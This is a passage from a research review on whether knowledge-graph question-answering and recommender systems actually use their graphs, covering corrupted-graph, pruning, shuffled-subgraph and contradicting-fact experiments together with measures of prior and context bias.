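Raman and colleagues repeated the experiment with KGCN and RippleNet, two systems that recommend music and films using a graph of facts about the items and have no text encoder. The score is AUC, the chance (here in per cent) that a system ranks an item the user engaged with above one the user did not. On the film data, MovieLens-20M, a graph raised AUC from 91.30 to 96.62 for KGCN and to 97.46 for RippleNet. Relation swapping changed neither figure, and relation replacement lowered them by only 0.12 and 0.01, so the relations hardly affect either system's accuracy. Deletion removed the whole benefit and slightly more, so the benefit cannot be a gain that remains after training, which is the explanation that fits OpenBookQA. RippleNet's accuracy depends on which items are linked. Rewiring lowered its AUC to 93.42, and a random set of neighbours lowered it to 92.11,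 whereas KGCN kept 96.21 even with random neighbours. Raman and colleagues suggest that RippleNet is more sensitive because it uses the direction of links and KGCN does not. The pattern on the music data, Last.FM, was similar. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, later tested several recommender systems on four datasets and found that removing, distorting or shrinking the graph did not necessarily lower accuracy, even for new users with little data.

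### How far the conclusion reaches

In the slides for their conference talk, Raman and colleagues ask whether these models use graph information in a way that makes sense to humans, and they answer no. In the paper they are more cautious, expressing doubts and allowing for two explanations that are more favorable to the models.

One explanation is that the models may be robust to noise, having learned from a large, untidy graph not to depend on any single fact. The design of MHGRN gives this some support, though it suggests a weakness in the network. Feng and colleagues included a term in the attention weights that rates each pair of consecutive relations, so that the network would not give high importance to illogical sequences such as AtLocation followed by CapableOf. But MHGRN then divides the weights by their sum. If every path that reaches an entity is illogical, the least illogical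 ones share the full weight and the message arrives at its usual strength, so the network has no simple way to detect that all its evidence is bad. Robustness also can't explain the CommonsenseQA results, where the simple corruptions did remove the benefit the models got from the graph.

The other explanation is that the original graph is faulty. Raman and colleagues found wrong relations in ConceptNet and report that changing relations sometimes corrected them, which could be why an altered graph occasionally did better. People even rated some paths from the RL-RR graph higher than their counterparts from the original. Such improvements must be mostly luck, since both relation replacement and RL-RR search for unlikely relations. But they still weaken the test, because the argument that a faithful model should do worse on an altered graph holds only if the original graph was accurate.

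The results for MHGRN and RN also can't simply be carried over to newer systems. BERT-Base is a small model from 2018, and how much a graph helps depends on the text encoder used with it. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, MHGRN added 3.8 points to BERT-Base on CommonsenseQA, 5.2 to the larger BERT-Large and 2.4 to RoBERTa-Large. RoBERTa-Large without a graph scored more than eleven points higher than BERT-Base with one. Newer systems mostly put the triples into the prompt as text, so the model reads the names of the relations instead of selecting a matrix by number. Wrong triples can be harmless there too, at least when they replace only irrelevant ones, but the mechanism is different. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a change in answer F1 of just 0.003 after such a replacement.

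## Simpler models and wrong graphs as controls

The corrupted graphs showed that MHGRN's accuracy on CommonsenseQA depends on the relations, but they did not show what the network does with them. To find out, researchers can remove parts of the network until accuracy falls, or replace the whole network with a model so simple that we know exactly what it computes. A related control keeps the network but gives it the graph from a different question.

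### Pruning three graph encoders

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN Is a Counter?* (GNN stands for graph neural network), pruned the graph encoders MHGRN, QA-GNN and the older KagNet. QA-GNN (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021), the most elaborate of the three, adds to the subgraph a context node that represents the question and one answer choice together, and links it to every entity that either of them mentions. A language model rates how relevant each entity is to the question. The network then passes messages between neighbours for several rounds, with attention weights that depend on the relation, the kinds of entity at either end and the relevance ratings.

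The pruning method, sparse variational dropout, adds noise to every weight in the network and learns how much noise each weight can take. A weight $w$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance $\alpha\theta^2$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x, w)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second compares the learned distribution of the weights, $q$, with a fixed distribution, $p$. The choice of $p$ makes this term favour a large $\alpha$, which means more noise. If noise in a weight would make the answers worse, the first term keeps $\alpha$ small. Otherwise $\alpha$ grows, $\theta$ shrinks to zero so that the noise does no harm, and the weight can be removed. The share of weights left in a layer then indicates how much the network depends on that layer.

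Pruning did not reduce accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, MHGRN rose from 71.11% to 72.66% and QA-GNN from 73.41% to 73.57%. In all three systems, the layers that read the entities' starting vectors lost nearly all their weights. A pruned network therefore has almost no information about which entity is which, and it treats "classroom" as just another entity that occurs in neither the question nor the answer. QA-GNN's layer for the relevance ratings was pruned away too, although the system Yasunaga and colleagues designed also uses the ratings to choose which 200 entities stay in the subgraph. The edge encoder, which receives the relation and the kinds of entity it connects, kept a large share of its weights.

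This shows that the entity vectors are dispensable, but the original networks may still use them. Pruning takes place during training, so a pruned network could have learned another way of answering.

### The Graph Soft Counter

Wang and colleagues then built a graph encoder, the Graph Soft Counter, from the parts that remained. A small network assigns each link a number between 0 and 1 based only on the link's relation and whether the node at each end is a question entity, an answer entity, another entity, or the context node. The remaining steps are all addition and use no learned weights.

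Let $w_{tu}$ be the number for the link from entity $t$ to entity $u$, and let $z$ be the context node. In each of two rounds, every link adds the current total of the entity it starts from to its own number, and every entity then adds up the links that lead into it. All entities start at zero, so the context node ends with

$$s_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{u \to z} \Big( w_{uz} + \sum_{t \to u} w_{tu} \Big).$$

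For each entity that the question or answer choice mentions, the counter adds up the numbers on the links leading into it, plus the number on its link to the context node. The system adds this graph score to a score from the text encoder and picks the choice with the highest total.

Here is the count for two choices in the desk question. The weights are invented, and so are all the links except the two through "classroom". The example leaves out links to and from the context node.

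| Choice | Links that count | Graph score |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolroom | classroom → child 0.3, classroom → schoolroom 0.4, learn → child 0.2, learn → schoolroom 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Patio | chair → sit 0.1, chair → patio 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each link exists in both directions, so an arrow can run from "classroom" to "child". If the text encoder scores patio at 2.0 and schoolroom at 1.5, the count brings the totals to 2.3 and 2.7, which changes the answer from patio to schoolroom.

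The answer path from child through classroom to schoolroom contributes 0.3 and 0.4 to this total. The counter adds the two numbers separately without checking that the links form a chain, so the total would still be 1.2 if "classroom" were linked only to "child" and some other entity had the link to "schoolroom". Some of that checking happens earlier, though, because Feng and colleagues build the subgraph from paths between the entities mentioned.

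Even these paths are unnecessary. The counter was most accurate when Wang and colleagues removed every entity that occurs in neither the question nor the answer choice, leaving only direct links between the words of the question and the answer. In the example, this would delete "classroom", "learn" and "chair", and with them all six links. This version scored 74.48%, compared with 74.40% when they allowed up to 32 entities.

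### How well counting does

Wang and colleagues also tried an even simpler method, which counts how often each type of link occurs and feeds the counts to a small neural network. All the systems below use RoBERTa-Large as the text encoder. The official test answers for CommonsenseQA are not public, so the scores come from the "in-house" split that researchers in this field share.

| Graph part | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Learned parameters in the graph part |
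|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.69 | 64.80 | – |
| MHGRN | 71.11 | 66.85 | 547,000 |
| QA-GNN | 73.41 | 67.80 | 2,845,000 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 74.48 | 70.33 | 3,000 |
| Plain counts, up to two links away | 74.13 | – | – |

The counter has about a thousandth of QA-GNN's parameters, and it doesn't need the stored entity vectors that make up most of the size of the other systems. The evidence that it matches QA-GNN is stronger than the evidence that it beats it. On the official CommonsenseQA test, the counter scored 76.2% and QA-GNN scored 76.1%. On OpenBookQA, Yasunaga and colleagues had reported 70.53% for QA-GNN, slightly above the counter's score. Wang and colleagues lowered this to 67.80% after finding that the original figure came from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions, when it should have come from the one that did best on the development questions.

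If adding up link types is as accurate as several rounds of attention over entity vectors, then accuracy on these questions doesn't show that a graph encoder reasons.

### Why a count can predict the answer

The number of links measures how closely ConceptNet associates an answer choice with the words in the question. Right answers tend to have close associations, so the number is a useful predictor. But the graph score depends on which entities the question mentions, not what it asks about them. "Where would a child never sit at a desk?" would give schoolroom the same graph score as before, as long as the software finds the same entities. The number of links is therefore spurious graph evidence, even when it leads to the right answer.

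CommonsenseQA comes from ConceptNet, where the correct answer is a neighbour of a concept in the question. This alone doesn't explain why counting works, because some of the wrong choices are neighbours of that concept too, and only details such as "sit" and "desk" separate them from the right one. If ConceptNet links those details to the right choice more often than to the wrong ones, counting will tend to favour the right choice.

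OpenBookQA helps to test this suspicion because its questions do not come from ConceptNet. The counter gained 5.5 points there, nearly as much as the 5.8 points on CommonsenseQA. So the construction of CommonsenseQA probably helps, but counting seems to work without it. However, MHGRN kept most of its gain on OpenBookQA when almost all triples were deleted at test time, so gains there may come from training. Wang and colleagues do not report the same test for their counter.

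The counter also shows how easily people can misread an explanation, even one that is completely faithful to the calculation. Wang and colleagues call the counter highly interpretable because one can print the weight of every link, and they list the 30 link types with the highest weights. The top nine all connect two entities from the question, led by the reverse of Desires at 0.96. Those links are almost the same for all five choices, so they add almost the same amount to every score and can hardly affect which choice wins. The answer depends mostly on links that touch an answer entity, and the highest weight among those is only 0.31.

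### The relation types that remain

Both of the paper's counting methods count links by type, although its title suggests that only the number of links matters. The edge encoder was the hardest part of QA-GNN to prune, apart from the final layer that outputs the score. This conflicts with one possible reading of the experiments by Raman and colleagues, that these systems hardly use relations.

The results conflict much less when the two question sets are considered separately. On CommonsenseQA, swapping relations removed MHGRN's benefit from the graph. We would expect this if MHGRN roughly counts links by type, because swapping puts links in the wrong categories. On OpenBookQA, corrupting relations did little harm, but neither did deleting nearly the whole graph.

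Counting by type may also explain how RL-RR could fill the graph with nonsense and keep half of the benefit. If links of one type have a high weight, a program can improve the count by relabelling links as that type wherever this favours correct answers, even if the new labels are absurd. This is only a conjecture, since RL-RR worked on MHGRN and RN, not on a counter.

It is also unclear how much of the useful information is in the relation. The edge encoder receives the relation together with the kinds of entity at both ends, and the pruning results don't separate their effects. Knowing that a link joins a question entity to an answer entity could be enough. Testing a counter that keeps the kinds of entity but drops the relation would settle this.

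### A simple model that suffices

MHGRN and QA-GNN may reach the same accuracy as a link counter by a different method, since a network with millions of weights can represent many things that a sum can't. In a pilot study, Yasunaga and colleagues trained QA-GNN to answer logical queries on a graph, such as one for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. QA-GNN ranked the correct answer in its top three in 40% of cases, compared with 15% for a language model alone. The study did not include a counter, but the result suggests that QA-GNN can get more out of a graph than a count of links when the task requires it.

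Wang and colleagues argue that their counter behaves like the other encoders because it gets many of the same questions right. The overlap was largest with another run of the counter, followed by QA-GNN, MHGRN and the text encoder alone. The models rank in the same order by accuracy, and a more accurate model generally shares more correct answers with any other model. Even two runs of the counter were both right on only 69% of questions, so these comparisons are noisy.

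A stronger test would compare the models on subgraphs rearranged so that every sum in the counter stays the same but the links no longer form a path from the question to the answer. The counter's score can't change, so if QA-GNN's answers did, QA-GNN would be using something besides the count.

### The graph of a different question

Aglionby and Teufel (2022), in *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering*, kept the encoders but shuffled the subgraphs among the questions, so a question about a desk might come with a graph about volcanoes. They reasoned that if the graph encoder contributed much to the model's answers, accuracy should fall to chance or below. Chance is 20% for CommonsenseQA and 25% for OpenBookQA.

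Two further experiments changed the models. The first removes the text vector from the final classifier's input, leaving only the graph encoder's output. The second also freezes the text encoder, so that it can't learn the task. The table shows mean accuracy over ten training runs.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, own graph | CommonsenseQA, other graph | OpenBookQA, own graph | OpenBookQA, other graph |
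|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-GNN, complete | 70.26 | 69.72 | 62.98 | 65.24 |
| MHGRN, complete | 69.71 | 69.07 | 65.98 | 65.50 |
| QA-GNN, no text vector | 64.68 | 60.68 | 52.36 | 53.66 |
| MHGRN, no text vector | 24.66 | 19.64 | 42.56 | 31.96 |
| QA-GNN, text encoder also frozen | 30.46 | 19.50 | 40.70 | 25.26 |
| MHGRN, text encoder also frozen | 24.45 | 19.76 | 41.04 | 36.00 |

The wrong graph made no significant difference to the complete models on either question set. Aglionby and Teufel conclude that the text encoder does most of the reasoning and that a path taken from the graph encoder can't faithfully explain the answer.

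The conclusion about explanations is sound even without the experiment, because an explanation drawn from one of two encoders leaves out whatever the other contributed. But the experiment is weaker evidence about whether a normally trained model uses its graph, for two reasons.

First, they retrained the models for each condition. A model trained only on irrelevant graphs can learn to ignore them and learn as much as it can from the text, while a model trained on relevant graphs may come to rely on them somewhat. Equal accuracy then means the graph added little to what the text encoder could learn without it. Raman and colleagues froze their models before changing the graph, which tests reliance more directly.

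Second, the graphs had added little accuracy that could be lost. RoBERTa-Large scores 68.69% on CommonsenseQA without a graph, so QA-GNN had gained about 1.6 points and MHGRN about 1.0. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN did worse than the text encoder alone. QA-GNN's published score on CommonsenseQA is 73.41%, but it scored 70.26% in these ten runs. That gap is a good reason not to make much of one- or two-point differences between graph encoders, including the counter's lead.

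The altered models are more informative. Without the text vector, QA-GNN still scored 60.68% with the wrong graphs, far above chance. The context node can explain this score, though the graph can't, because the node carries the text encoder's output into the graph encoder. MHGRN, which uses the text only to weight its paths, fell to chance.

With the text encoder frozen, the right graph was worth 11 points to QA-GNN on CommonsenseQA and 15 on OpenBookQA. The subgraphs therefore do contain useful information, most of which becomes redundant once a strong text encoder has learned the task. This also counts against one of Aglionby and Teufel's own suggestions. They suspect that the CommonsenseQA subgraphs hold nothing useful, because MHGRN got only 24.66% from them without the text vector. It seems more likely that MHGRN couldn't learn to use them under that restriction. (Its OpenBookQA figures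 for the wrong graphs are hard to interpret, as they varied by 10 to 13 points between runs.)

### False facts during training

A similar control applies to systems that learn facts in training rather than looking them up. In *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter* (2023), Cao, Tang and colleagues replaced people, places and organisations in the training material. In the milder version, the replacement has the same type, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" becomes "Bill Gates is the CEO of Apple". In the harsher version, it has a different type, so the sentence becomes "Microsoft is the CEO of Apple".

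They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia with 93% of the paragraphs altered. They also trained two systems that take facts from Wikidata: ERNIE, which adds entity vectors to the text, and K-Adapter, which learns from the relations between entities. They altered 91% of the training examples for ERNIE and 84% for K-Adapter.

BERT did learn the false facts. Its score on LAMA, a test that asks a model to fill in the missing word of a factual sentence, fell from 28.18 to 11.62 with the milder replacements and to 10.34 with the harsher ones. But after further training on other tasks, the difference nearly vanished. With the milder replacements, the score was 50.38 instead of 50.36 on the question set Natural Questions, and 88.40 instead of 88.58 on the fact-checking set FEVER. Of all the comparisons, only ERNIE's score on FewRel, a set for classifying relations, dropped significantly, from 88.41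 to 86.88 and 85.15. Cao and colleagues attribute this drop to FewRel drawing on the same source of facts as ERNIE.

Adding facts in training therefore seems to help mostly for reasons other than their truth. It may give a model practice in recognising names and sentence patterns, which a false sentence naming Bill Gates instead of Tim Cook as the head of Apple would also provide. The evidence is stronger for BERT than for ERNIE, whose LAMA score fell by only about four points, so the false facts had changed less of its stored information. The evidence is also limited to particular tasks, and many of these, such as finding names in a passage, supply the relevant text, so a model can do them without having stored who runs Apple.

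### Graph encoders joined to large language models

Some newer systems turn the graph into a few vectors, called graph tokens, and insert them among the word vectors in a language model's prompt. Researchers have run similar controls on this design, mostly with small language models such as Llama-3-8B and with tasks other than answering questions from a knowledge graph.

*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) replaced the graph tokens with ten learned vectors that are the same for every input and contain no graph. The task was to sort items such as products or scientific papers into categories. On four of six datasets, a system called GraphToken scored between 0.5 points below and 1.8 points above this control. On the other two, Cora and CiteSeer, the control scored much lower than GraphToken (28.69% against 86.72% on Cora). Petkar and colleagues conclude that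 the graph is necessary for these two datasets and that the text is enough for the other four. The claim that text is enough is doubtful for at least two of the four, Computers and Photo. Ordinary graph networks without a language model reached 94% on Computers and 97% on Photo, while GraphToken reached 76% and 77%, so GraphToken was missing a lot of available information.

They also built CLEGR, a set of questions about invented subway maps, which no model can know from training. GraphToken again did no better than the control, even on questions that require finding a route. However, every model also received the map as text, so the result shows only that the graph encoder added nothing to that text, not that the models could do without the graph.

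A system can also fail in the opposite way, by reading an answer from the graph tokens and ignoring the question. In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked six graph-tokenizing systems for the least probable category of an item instead of the most probable. One of them, LLaGA, still gave the original category for about 97% of the items it had first classified correctly.

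In *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their system, S²GE, with normal graph tokens, with the same tokens in shuffled order, and with none. S²GE predicts how many links separate two entities, from one to five. Each answer is equally common, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The results are percentages of exactly correct answers from a single training run.

| Graph | Normal | None | Shuffled |
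|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP (publications) | 34.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Biomedical | 57.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GoodReads (books) | 76.6 | 9.8 | 34.2 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 52.0 | 19.5 | 51.3 |

The biomedical row shows why a no-graph baseline matters. The score is 57.8% with the graph and 57.1% without it, and the first figure alone would look like successful use of the graph. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior, but a preference for certain answers can't by itself score above 20% when all five answers are equally common. The model must be inferring the distance from something else in the input, perhaps the names of the two entities.

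The tokens clearly matter on GoodReads and PubMed. Their order hardly matters on PubMed, possibly because the input also includes notes on each entity's role and its distance from the two endpoints. Removing the notes on distance and number of links lowered accuracy on PubMed from 52.0% to 45.9%. Scores below 20% mean the system often produced invalid answers, so unfamiliar input may explain part of those drops.

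Guo and colleagues also compared S²GE with a plain graph network, question by question. On PubMed the two had similar accuracies, 52.0% and 47.5%, but at least one of them was right on 72.8% of the questions. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 75%. Each system missed more than 40% of the questions that the other got right, so similar scores are poor evidence that two systems work the same way.

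## Giving a model facts that contradict what it knows

In KG-RAG, the language model reads the triples as text and may accept or reject a false one. It has often also learned an answer in training. Replacing the correct triples with unrelated or contradictory ones helps to show whether the model's answer comes from the graph or from training, provided there is a no-graph baseline.

### Unrelated triples around the answer path

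Arquimedes Canedo of Siemens ran a large set of such experiments for *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, testing GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiments use 125 questions about Wikidata entities, each with a subgraph of 50 triples. Canedo built the subgraphs without a retriever, using the database query that comes with each question. The query supplies the answer path, and true facts about nearby entities make up the rest of the subgraph. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

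There were two main prompts. Under the strict prompt, the model had to answer "using only the provided facts", begin with the word "Answer" and list the triples it had used. The permissive prompt set no format and invited the model to combine the triples with its own knowledge.

The 0.003 change in F1 mentioned earlier was a slight rise (95% confidence interval −0.019 to +0.031). It comes from an experiment with four of the models and the strict prompt, in which Canedo kept the answer path and replaced everything else with triples from another question's subgraph. To rule out answers from memory, Canedo also looked at the 48 questions that the models could not answer at all without a graph. F1 rose by 0.015 on those questions, again indistinguishable from zero, so memory does not explain the result.

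The replacement still left about half of the prompt relevant, because the answer path takes up 23 of the 50 triples on average. The new triples also didn't contradict anything. A model asked about a university in Seoul can skip facts about a Brazilian footballer by reading the names. The experiment shows that these models tolerate irrelevant facts, but it doesn't test whether they tolerate false statements about the entity in the question.

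### Replacing the whole subgraph

Canedo then removed the answer path too, by giving each question the complete subgraph of a different question. These are the F1 scores for all six models:

| Triples in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 (see below) |

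Under the permissive prompt, F1 fell by 0.396. It is tempting to read this as the damage done by wrong triples, but most of it would have happened with no triples at all, because the model also lost the right ones. With $A$ for the score with the original graph, $A'$ for the altered one and $A_0$ for no graph, as before, the fall splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A - A'}_{0.396} = \underbrace{(A - A_0)}_{0.328} + \underbrace{(A_0 - A')}_{0.068}.$$

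Of this fall, 0.328 is the loss of what the right subgraph had added to the model's own knowledge. Only the remaining 0.068, about a sixth of the fall, can be suppression, meaning that the wrong triples kept the model from giving answers it would have given without them.

Even that figure is uncertain. The 0.299 came from a plain request to answer to the best of the model's knowledge, not from the permissive prompt, so the two scores differ in their prompts as well as their triples. Nobody ran the permissive prompt without triples, and its score could have been higher or lower than 0.299, so Canedo is too generous in treating 0.068 as a bound on the size of the suppression.

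The average also conceals large differences between models. GPT-5 scored higher with a wrong subgraph than with none (0.387 against 0.334), and so did GPT-5 Mini (0.356 against 0.282). For the overall average to fall by 0.068, the other four models must have lost an average of about 0.13. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027 with the wrong subgraph. Every model received the same prompts, so the mismatch can't easily explain why some scores rose and others fell sharply.

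When the models were given a wrong subgraph, their correct answers came from memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they couldn't.

An older experiment supports this division. In *Counter-intuitive*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) damaged Wikidata subgraphs by deleting entities or replacing them with random ones. On LC-QuAD 2.0, ChatGPT answered 50.6% of the questions with the full subgraph and 16.4% with none. It answered 19.2% when 90% of the entities were deleted and 17.6% when 90% were replaced, so false facts lowered the score only about a point and a half more than missing ones. On QALD-7, ChatGPT answered 71.5% of the questions without a subgraph, but replacement lowered its score to 54.3%. Suppression is easier to see there because ChatGPT already knew more of the answers, though the set has only 64 questions. Deletion also lowered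 the QALD-7 score, to 62.4%, although the paper states that a mostly deleted graph was always better than none.

### A retracted finding

The strict column of Canedo's table has a different explanation. The models were instructed to use only the facts provided, and they followed that instruction even when no facts were provided. With no triples, the strict prompt gave an F1 of 0.035, against 0.299 for the plain request. A rephrased version of the strict prompt gave 0.019.

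This obedience had misled Canedo before. An early comparison used the strict prompt when the model had a graph but dropped the restriction when it had none, because telling the model to use the facts seemed pointless without any. The graph appeared to harm answers to questions that need three or four steps. Canedo retracts this finding because the comparison changed both the instruction and the graph. The table shows the effect of the correct subgraph on F1 under three comparisons.

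| Steps to the answer | Questions | Strict with graph, unrestricted without (retracted) | Strict in both | Permissive with graph, plain request without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | Helped | +0.809 | +0.699 |
| 2 | 36 | Helped | +0.521 | +0.234 |
| 3 | 29 | −0.082 | +0.268 | +0.061 |
| 4 | 12 | −0.338 | +0.147 | −0.120 |

Canedo prefers the comparison that uses the strict prompt in both conditions. It is the best matched, but it is narrow. In its baseline, the model is not allowed to use its memory and has no other source, so almost any relevant triple will help. Someone deciding whether to add a graph would want to know how the model does when it is free to answer by itself, and the last column comes closer to measuring that. In that column, the graph helps a lot with short questions and may hurt with the longest ones. Canedo acknowledges that this remains open.

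The decline can't be attributed to the number of steps either. All the questions with one or two steps come from LC-QuAD 2.0 and all the longer ones from QALD-10, so any difference between short and long questions could be a difference between the two sets. The subgraph contains the answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but only 16 of the 43 from QALD. The models also scored higher on QALD without a graph, at 0.427 compared with 0.231 on LC-QuAD. One question asks where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, but its supposedly correct subgraph has triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond, because the software picked the wrong Alexander. A model that could answer correctly without the graph can only do worse if it relies on those triples alone.

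The table of F1 scores suggests that the strict prompt lowers F1 by about 0.05 when the graph is right, but that number depends on the scoring program. The program looks for a line that begins with "Answer", which only the strict prompt requires, and has a fallback for free text. The strict prompt scores 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the fallback and 0.039 higher without it, and both differences are statistically significant. Canedo concludes that the experiment cannot measure how much the strict prompt lowers performance when the graph is right.

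### Whether a wrong subgraph goes undetected

Canedo argues from these results that a model's answers don't show when its subgraph is wrong. An attacker who can write to the knowledge base could then change answers without putting a suspicious instruction in a prompt, so organisations should guard changes to the graph as carefully as they guard prompts.

The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for its premise. Canedo scored the answers and the cited triples, but did not count how often the output mentioned that the supplied facts were irrelevant. He attributes the score of 0.005 under the strict prompt to models declining to answer. A model that declines has not been misled, and in a real system its refusal would alert the user. Unlike triples crafted to deceive, the substituted subgraphs offered no tempting wrong answer, and Canedo says that the substitution is not a poisoning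 experiment.

The 0.006 figure is the stronger reason to protect the graph. A model that knows nothing about a subject can't fall back on its own knowledge, whatever its prompt allows.

### Facts that no model could have learned

Invented facts are also the cleanest test of whether a model uses its graph. Without the graph, the model can only guess, so any accuracy above that baseline must come from the graph.

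Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested whether facts from a knowledge graph help models answer medical questions, using their own company's graph database. They compared four models, from the small GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2. For questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, they used PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. In the more elaborate version of the test, another model, GPT-4.1, wrote queries for the graph and corrected those that failed. No model's accuracy changed meaningfully with the graph; GPT-4.1-nano went from 71.3% to 72.7% and GPT-5.2 from 92.7% to 92.0%. With a graph of fictional drugs and diseases, the same procedure raised accuracy from 21–23%, about the level of guessing among four options, to 99–100%.

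They then mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones in a single graph. The graph didn't raise the models' scores on the textbook facts, but raised them by about 70 to 78 points on the invented ones. This contrast supports the paper's title less than it appears to, because the researchers chose textbook facts the models reliably knew. All four models scored 100% on those without a graph and had no room to improve.

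The result for PrimeKG is also less clear than the title implies. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru infer that the graph was redundant because the models had already learned its contents. But a licensing question describes a patient and asks for a judgement. The fact that decides the answer may not be in the graph, or the query may have fetched something else. Their query writer got a non-empty result for 82% of the questions, but those results weren't necessarily useful.

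Canedo's experiment also limits the claim. Wikidata triples more than doubled the F1 of six models, from 0.299 to 0.627, even though Wikidata was almost certainly in their training data. Models evidently can't always recall facts in their training data, so it is safer to say that a graph helps with facts the model can't produce by itself.

Models can also infer some new facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training, and the models got about 84% right without a graph. Drug names follow conventions, and an ending such as "-drostat" points to high blood pressure. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer. Its name gives no hint of its use, and the models got it right in only one of twelve attempts. A researcher who assumes that models don't know recent facts can therefore credit the graph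 with answers that the model inferred from a name.

With the invented graph, a simple program with no language model also answered every question correctly by looking up the entry and matching it to an option. The models' near-perfect scores show that they take facts from a graph when they have no competing belief, but the task required little more than copying.

### Prior bias and context bias

To study competing beliefs, the graph has to contradict an answer the model would have given. The usual measures come from work on text documents. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one in which they had altered the answer. They define two kinds of error:

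- Prior bias is the probability that the final answer is wrong when the document is right and the model's unaided answer was wrong. The model fails to let the document correct it.
- Context bias is the probability that the final answer is wrong when the document is wrong and the model's unaided answer was right. The model lets the document mislead it.

When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time. In the opposite case, it stuck to its own mistake only 4.1% of the time. Claude Opus was harder to mislead, at 31.3%, and about as easy to correct, at 4.2%. (The paper also lists biases of exactly half this size, apparently because it divides by all the questions instead of the relevant half.)

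Models were more likely to accept an altered value if it was close to the truth. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, while the reference gave 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when given a document that stated 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document stated 300 mg. Models also gave the document's answer more often when they had been less confident in their own. GPT-4 followed documents less when Wu and colleagues prompted it to use reasonable judgment than when they told it to follow them strictly.

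### Altered answers in WebQSP

In the 2026 master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro applied this design to knowledge graphs. Dell'Oro renamed every correct answer to 1,462 WebQSP questions wherever it occurred in the question's graph. The links and relations stayed the same, so the answer path still existed but ended at a different name. Dell'Oro used four degrees of change. A slight change turns Benjamin Franklin into Thomas Washington, a significant one into Yi Zhou, and a comical one into Benjamjam Franklerford. The fourth, called "uncomprehensible", replaces the name with eight meaningless characters.

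The thesis tested RoG and GCR, with GPT-4.1-nano as the model that reads the paths and gives the final answer. The strict prompt warned that the answer might look incorrect or incomprehensible and ended, "Formulate the answer based solely on the reasoning paths." The table shows, in per cent, how often each system gave the altered answer from the graph and how often it gave the original answer, which was no longer in the graph.

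| Graph | GCR: altered answer | GCR: original answer | RoG: altered answer | RoG: original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64 | 10 | 50 | 21 |
| Significant | 52 | 11 | 39 | 20 |
| Comical | 63 | 10 | 42 | 25 |
| Meaningless characters | 24 | 21 | 7 | 35 |

With the unaltered graph, GCR gave the graph's answer to 87% of the questions and RoG to 80%. The model got 58% right without a graph. The altered graphs no longer contained the original names, so when the model gave an original answer, it must have used its parametric knowledge, against explicit instructions.

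The dip at the significant level may be partly an artefact. The thesis prints the same prompt for altering places as for altering people, including the requirement for a first and last name. If Dell'Oro used it for the 500 questions about places, it replaced some cities with people's names, and a model would reasonably be less likely to give "Yi Zhou" as someone's birthplace.

For the two biases, Dell'Oro counted only questions for which at least one correct path had reached the final model. The full GPT-4.1 answered only 86 questions, so its figures are rough.

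| Measure, in per cent | GCR, nano | RoG, nano | GCR, GPT-4.1 | RoG, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior bias, original graph | 16 | 24 | 24 | 11 |
| Context bias, slight | 72 | 57 | 72 | 53 |
| Context bias, significant | 59 | 46 | 76 | 49 |
| Context bias, comical | 69 | 50 | 73 | 51 |
| Context bias, meaningless characters | 28 | 8 | 50 | 16 |

If we exclude the meaningless strings, the models replaced a correct answer with an altered one in roughly half to three quarters of cases. They did so more often with GCR's paths than with RoG's, perhaps because GCR supplies ten paths instead of three, though the thesis doesn't test this.

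The prior biases are probably too high. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the unaided answers marked wrong and found that 44 were acceptable and the answer key was at fault. Many of the answers treated as mistakes were therefore correct, and a model that kept them was counted as biased toward its prior knowledge. The thesis's comparison with *ClashEval* is also wrong, because it gives GPT-4o's context bias as 31.3%, which is Claude Opus's figure.

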